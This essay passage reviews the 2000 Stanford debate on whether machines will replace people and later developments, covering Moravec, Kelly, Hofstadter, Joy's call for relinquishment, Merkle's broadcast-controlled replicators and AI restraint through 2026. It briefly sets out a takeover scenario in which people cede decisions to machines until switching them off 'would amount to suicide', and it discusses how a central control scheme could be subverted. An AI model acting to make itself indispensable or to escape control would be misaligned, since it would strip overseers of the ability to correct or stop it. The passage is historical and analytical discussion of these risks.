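Machines therefore learned to reason, which Moravec had put last, before they could do housework dependably. He had reason to expect this. In 1988 he had observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests and extremely hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He nevertheless expected robots to learn about the physical world first. The fourth generation would reason about abstract information from the third generation's simulator, then test the resulting plan in the simulator. Language models instead learned to reason from text.

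A lack of training data is a likelier explanation for the delay than a shortage of computing. The internet holds an enormous amount of writing but no comparable record of how it feels to grip a wet plate. Computing is not in short supply. At the price Kurzweil quoted in 2025, $1,000 buys about half a million times the computing power of a guppy's brain, and more than Moravec thought an efficient copy of the human brain would need.

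The order in which machines gain abilities affects whether they could replace people. A machine that can prove theorems but cannot repair a power station still needs people to keep it running. If robots' physical skills catch up, that dependence could end quickly, because the machines will already be able to reason.

### Kelly's many minds

Kelly answered the symposium's question with "no way". His argument began with biology, where he said species rarely displace one another. New species usually fit in among the existing ones, and he attributed extinctions to comets or a species' own internal troubles. In a later written version of the talk, he added that inventing a new niche is much easier than taking an occupied one.

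He then took out a pocket calculator. He said it was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, but nobody felt threatened because it was so unlike a person. He drew a chart in the air with whales, people, a guppy and a hamster scattered across it and the calculator in a far corner. He said engineers would fill the empty space with a million or two million other minds, each with its own abilities. He later wrote that there was no reason to copy human intelligence, because people can create it so easily by having children.

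The ecological premise is weaker than he made it sound. Moravec had argued in his 1999 book that, on the contrary, species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America, where mammals from North America displaced most of the marsupials after a land bridge formed at Panama. Humans are an even closer comparison, since they have wiped out many species without the help of a catastrophe such as a comet impact. New species may usually fit in, but that is little evidence that a newcomer better at nearly everything would do the same.

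In his talk, Kelly guessed that technology "wants to do whatever humans do", with the work spread over a million different machines, and he accepted that people would face many competitors. But a worker who loses each part of her job to a different machine is no better off than one who loses the whole job to a single machine. Kelly replied that people would be free to do anything they wanted, but he didn't explain who would pay them.

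General-purpose models count against his picture of specialists, since one model can do arithmetic, translate, write programs and discuss philosophy. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, wrote that AIs now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. Companies adapt the same few models to thousands of jobs, but that is more like training one species for many trades than breeding a million species. Companies also had a good reason to imitate human abilities, because employers already pay for them.

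Kelly was more accurate about how strange the new minds would be. A system that can produce expert mathematics but struggles with routine office work does not fit on a single scale from guppy to person. He still defended this part of his view in 2017, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind is likely to lead on all of them. To replace people, however, a machine only has to be good enough at the things they are paid or needed for.

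Drake's part in the debate is mostly lost. The Integrity Papers has the fullest account, but it covers his search for extraterrestrials and contains no answer to the symposium's question. He showed a cartoon of an alien correcting his equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The alien had crossed out a factor of 0.2, which made the number five times larger. Drake also said that search technology was about a thousand times short of what was needed to monitor the whole sky. Kelly's comparison between AI and contact with aliens is probably the best explanation for why Drake was on the panel.

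### Hofstadter after the symposium

Hofstadter remained sceptical for years. In a 2007 interview he complained that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them, likening the result to good food blended with dog excrement. He had published a paper, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", in a 2005 volume honouring Holland. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's report on a later Stanford meeting where Hofstadter and Kurzweil both spoke, describes the paper as a discussion of his philosophical reservations. The blogger thought Hofstadter's best point at the meeting was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

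Hofstadter did not think merging with machines would save anyone. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quoted him in 2008 as saying that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life". He preferred a world where computers were still very stupid.

Hofstadter's scepticism had always been mixed with fear. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), an online discussion, includes a long extract from a book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describing a 2014 meeting at Google where Hofstadter told engineers that he was terrified. He had once predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue had proved him wrong. A program called EMI, which composed in the style of Chopin, upset him more. He had a pianist play one of EMI's mazurkas and one of Chopin's at a leading music school, and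 many of the teachers thought EMI's was the real one. He told Mitchell that he was very sceptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, but that perhaps only the timescale was wrong.

By June 2023, Hofstadter had mostly stopped doubting the timescale. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had expected human-level machines to take hundreds of years, but now felt they might eclipse humanity in five years, or twenty, though he had no way of knowing. Machines would succeed us, and might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He could have accepted this over several centuries, but not over a few years. This is much closer to Moravec's view that machines will replace us than to Kurzweil's view that we will merge with them, but Hofstadter did not share Moravec's cheerfulness. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes an essay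 from the same summer in which Hofstadter called large language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were filling the world with fakery.

Language models also challenge Hofstadter's theory of the mind. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* took from it that intelligence depends on self-reference, or "strange loops". Hofstadter was astonished that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Aaronson similarly points out that nobody had to build self-reference into these systems, and that their ability to talk about themselves is a by-product. One objection is that a language model does have a loop, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Aaronson regards this as ordinary feedback. The theory may still explain what makes a self, even if intelligence turns out not to need one.

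Hofstadter seems to hold something like that view now. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a letter, circulating by July 2025, from Hofstadter to a reader who believed he had found consciousness in a language model. In 2023 Hofstadter had said that something in GPT-4 seemed to merit the word "I", but he found nothing like genuine thinking in the passages this reader sent him. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiencing the physical world, with suffering, joy and a fear of death. He had received dozens of similar emails and blamed the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see understanding in a fluent machine. Kurzweil had predicted that people would believe machines that claimed to be conscious, and some of Hofstadter's correspondents already do, though Hofstadter thinks they are mistaken.

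## Whether dangerous technologies should be given up

Joy accepted most of what Kurzweil and Moravec forecast, which was why he wanted people to prevent some of it. He argued that new technologies would soon let small groups cause destruction that once required a government, and that people should give up the most dangerous technologies. At Stanford, Merkle and Moravec opposed him, and Kurzweil gave them some support. The Extropians post lists Koza on Joy's side but doesn't include his argument. Koza could doubt that machines would soon think and still fear engineered diseases without contradicting himself, because such diseases don't depend on artificial intelligence.

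### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with Searle when Kurzweil came over, and Searle and Kurzweil resumed an argument about whether people would become robots. Joy respected Kurzweil as an inventor and was struck that he thought intelligent robots were coming soon.

Joy had expected Moore's law to end around 2010. Then, in the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical, and he concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times more powerful. That October he gave a short talk, printed as Joy (2000), *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, in which he described the dangers but asked only for a discussion of what people wanted to become. In the *Wired* essay, he proposed relinquishment.

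Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a molecular machine or a robot might make copies of itself. If each copy made another every hour and nothing stopped them, there would be more than a trillion after 40 hours. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually needed large programmes, but Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge. Later that year he told a conference in Maine that this was like giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000).

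Joy feared a different disaster from each technology. Genetic engineering could produce a plague, and nanotechnology could produce "grey goo", tiny replicators that outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. For robots, he cited a passage that Kurzweil had reprinted in his book, in which people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had badly injured a friend of Joy's, wrote the passage. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

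He considered two alternatives to relinquishment and rejected both. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and defensive shields might be as dangerous as the things they guarded against, since an artificial immune system for the biosphere could attack the biosphere itself. He defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those for weapons treaties, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work and report it when they saw it. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but terrorists could then copy them easily.

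The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against these weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, and the treaty still has no inspectors. Joy also never said exactly which knowledge people should give up, so it is unclear whether he wanted to stop a few experiments or a whole science.

### What he said on the day

Joy's talk may have been better than his essay. An attendee who had read the essay first wrote in *Re: Event on April 1* that Joy would have convinced more people if he had published his talk instead, and that he did an admirable job in front of a hostile audience. (The same attendee thought Merkle did far better.)

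The Extropians post was less admiring. Its author remembered Joy saying that people would be able to make extremely virulent germs in their basements, and that only a few of the world's millions of dangerous people would have to try. Joy gave few details of how relinquishment would work, though he mentioned arms control treaties and, once, strict liability for companies. In a footnote to his own essay, he notes that no company could pay for destroying the biosphere.

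The attendee also believed that Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30–50%, not counting other horrible outcomes. Joy's essay gives no estimate of his own. It cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which implies a risk below 50%. It adds that these estimates leave out horrible outcomes short of extinction. The attendee's range matches these figures and has the same caveat, so Joy was probably quoting Leslie and Kurzweil, and the attendee mistook their numbers for his. Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries, which the essay does not mention.

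### Merkle on attack, defence and control

Merkle thought responsible people should develop nanotechnology first. The Integrity Papers paraphrases him as warning that somebody with a different view of the world might otherwise develop it before them. In a later interview, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that if relinquishment is 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% will develop the technology.

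This is a good argument about deliberate attacks but a poor one about accidents. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 1% a year. If a ban stops 99.99% of them, one is left, and even if it is a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe than each of the others was, the total risk falls to 0.01%. But if the remaining laboratory is planning an attack, the ban has stopped everyone else who might have worked on a defence. Joy had both cases in mind, but in Walker, *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he said he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw.

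Joy and Merkle sat side by side for most of the afternoon and argued several times. According to The Integrity Papers, Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle gave an evasive answer. Joy answered the question himself in the interview with Walker, saying that attack has the advantage because defence has to be perfect. He said no single action can block every virus, least of all one that nobody has seen before.

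However, defence has to be perfect only if one failure is fatal. Doctors can contain many outbreaks after they start, so the answer depends on whether a replicator spreads faster than people can respond, which probably differs between technologies. If Merkle didn't know the answer for nanotechnology, it was reasonable not to give one, but his advice to hurry also depends on it. If nanotechnology favours attackers, responsible developers who build it first will still make the danger arrive sooner, because other people will eventually learn what they know.

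Merkle's technical answer was the broadcast architecture, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes in detail. A central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many tiny constructors. The constructors store no plans, so they cannot copy themselves, or do anything else, without the signal. Freitas and Merkle call this "inherently safe", especially if the computer is large and under direct human control. They compare it to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. The comparison supports the engineering better than the safety claim, because a cell carries its own plans and reproduces by itself.

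The Extropians poster was not convinced, because anybody who found a security flaw could broadcast bad instructions. It seemed simpler to build machines that did one task and then stopped working. Another member of the list replied in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* that there would be far fewer control systems to protect, and that each could have more backups. That is a reasonable answer about accidents, but it doesn't help against somebody who wants a weapon, since they could put the plans back inside the machine.

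### Moravec on immune systems and competition

Moravec thought people's apprehension was largely a fear of change. In the transcript from organism.earth, he compared the new technologies to dynamite. Anyone can learn from books how to make a bomb, so the knowledge already reproduces itself, yet societies have developed ways of dealing with bombers. He said organisms evolved immune systems in much the same way, after some began to eat others. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but for every person who made it, a thousand would then work on stopping it.

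The dynamite comparison misses Joy's point because an explosion does not spread, even though knowledge of explosives does. The argument about mobilisation is better. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers had vaccines ready within a year of identifying the virus, much as Moravec would have expected, but the World Health Organization still estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years. A deadlier disease would leave less time to respond and fewer people to do it. Immune systems also evolved over a very long time, as countless organisms died and others survived, whereas humanity cannot learn from its own extinction. Moravec's idea of escaping disease by copying minds into computers would help only if people could do so before the disease arrived.

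He also argued that relinquishment was impossible. Joy had said that the technologies needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale. Moravec agreed, and concluded that the possibility of stopping them was "essentially zero" because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at the expense of another. He recalled a slogan from the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

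This is difficult for Joy because it relies on his own premise that a few people in a basement could build a weapon, and inspectors would struggle to find them. Joy's best answer is that relinquishment has to come before the discovery, while the work still needs experts and good laboratories, since, as he wrote, ideas cannot go back in the box once they are out. But that requires people to recognise a discovery as dangerous before anyone has made it.

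Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, did not think society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions on AI, though mostly on software and data centres, so Moravec judged the incentives much better than Reddy did.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

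Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was ceasing all hardware and software development because it might harm the world. The Integrity Papers says that everyone laughed while Joy sat looking hurt. Half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that going full speed on everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise. Only this report describes the concession, and its writer liked Joy, but the concession fits what Kurzweil published six months later.

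In that reply, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He accepted that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he objected to giving up whole fields, which he argued would deny treatments to people with cancer, amount to economic suicide, and drive research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists, for example, would agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment, or that carried its own code for replication. Regulators, new defences and computer-assisted surveillance would address the remaining dangers.

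Joy had not asked anyone to cancel all genetic medicine, so part of this reply is aimed at a position he did not clearly hold. The argument about driving research underground also applies to Kurzweil's own bans, since a terrorist could ignore a narrow rule as easily as a broad one. But narrow rules let everyone else keep working on defences. Kurzweil thought that he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up. That disagreement is smaller than the fake press release suggested, but it matters because Kurzweil's version requires somebody to know in advance which small part of a field is dangerous.

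He also admitted that the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology. Merkle's safeguard therefore does nothing about engineered diseases, which Joy expected first.

Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that defences had kept the damage to less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He added that deadlier replicators would provoke a much stronger response. That is probably true, but programmers improved their defences after thousands of successful attacks, and an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup.

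### Restraint since 2000

No one has built self-replicating nanomachines, though Joy had thought the breakthrough quite likely by 2020. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book had described the danger, later said that nanotechnology did not need self-replication. According to the Foresight Institute, which he founded, his group had turned to desktop factories as a simpler and more efficient design. Nanotechnologists could therefore give up free-living replicators and lose almost nothing, so their example is little evidence that people would give up something profitable.

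Mirror-image bacteria are a better test. The molecules of life have a handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of these molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, arguing that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves. The group thought it was at least a decade away, so they were acting early, as Joy had wanted. Their proposal was also narrow, as Kurzweil had wanted, because it left researchers free to make mirror molecules for medicines. The proposal has not yet been seriously tested, since nobody can build a mirror bacterium and there is little money in trying.

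Restraint has fared much worse in AI, which has enormous commercial value. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Companies carried on, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that critics of the company had cited this decision in a statement that month. Moravec's argument about competition predicts this lack of restraint. The United States could give up biological weapons unilaterally because it still had nuclear ones, whereas an AI company that stops alone may lose its business. An agreement that bound every developer would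 remove much of that competitive pressure, so the argument against pausing alone does not count against a joint pause.

Recent cyberattacks support Kurzweil's point about defences, at least for computers. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were of familiar kinds, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks also support part of Joy's argument, since cheap tools have given more people the ability to do harm.

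Joy complained in 2000 that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar complaint in August 2026. Weise reports in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* that Gates accused the industry of knowingly playing down the threats because too much money was at stake. His fears included bioterrorism.

Joy kept arguing his case for some years. He discussed the subject with Kurzweil again in December 2001, in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), and was still worried about a catastrophe when he spoke to Wired for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, after leaving Sun. He seems to have said little in public about relinquishment lately. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, a notice for a talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 and the future of AI, describes him as an investor in an AI company and its unpaid adviser.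 This doesn't show that he has changed his mind, since he said in the essay that he would keep improving software unless he came to believe that it was making the world more dangerous, in which case he would be morally obliged to stop.
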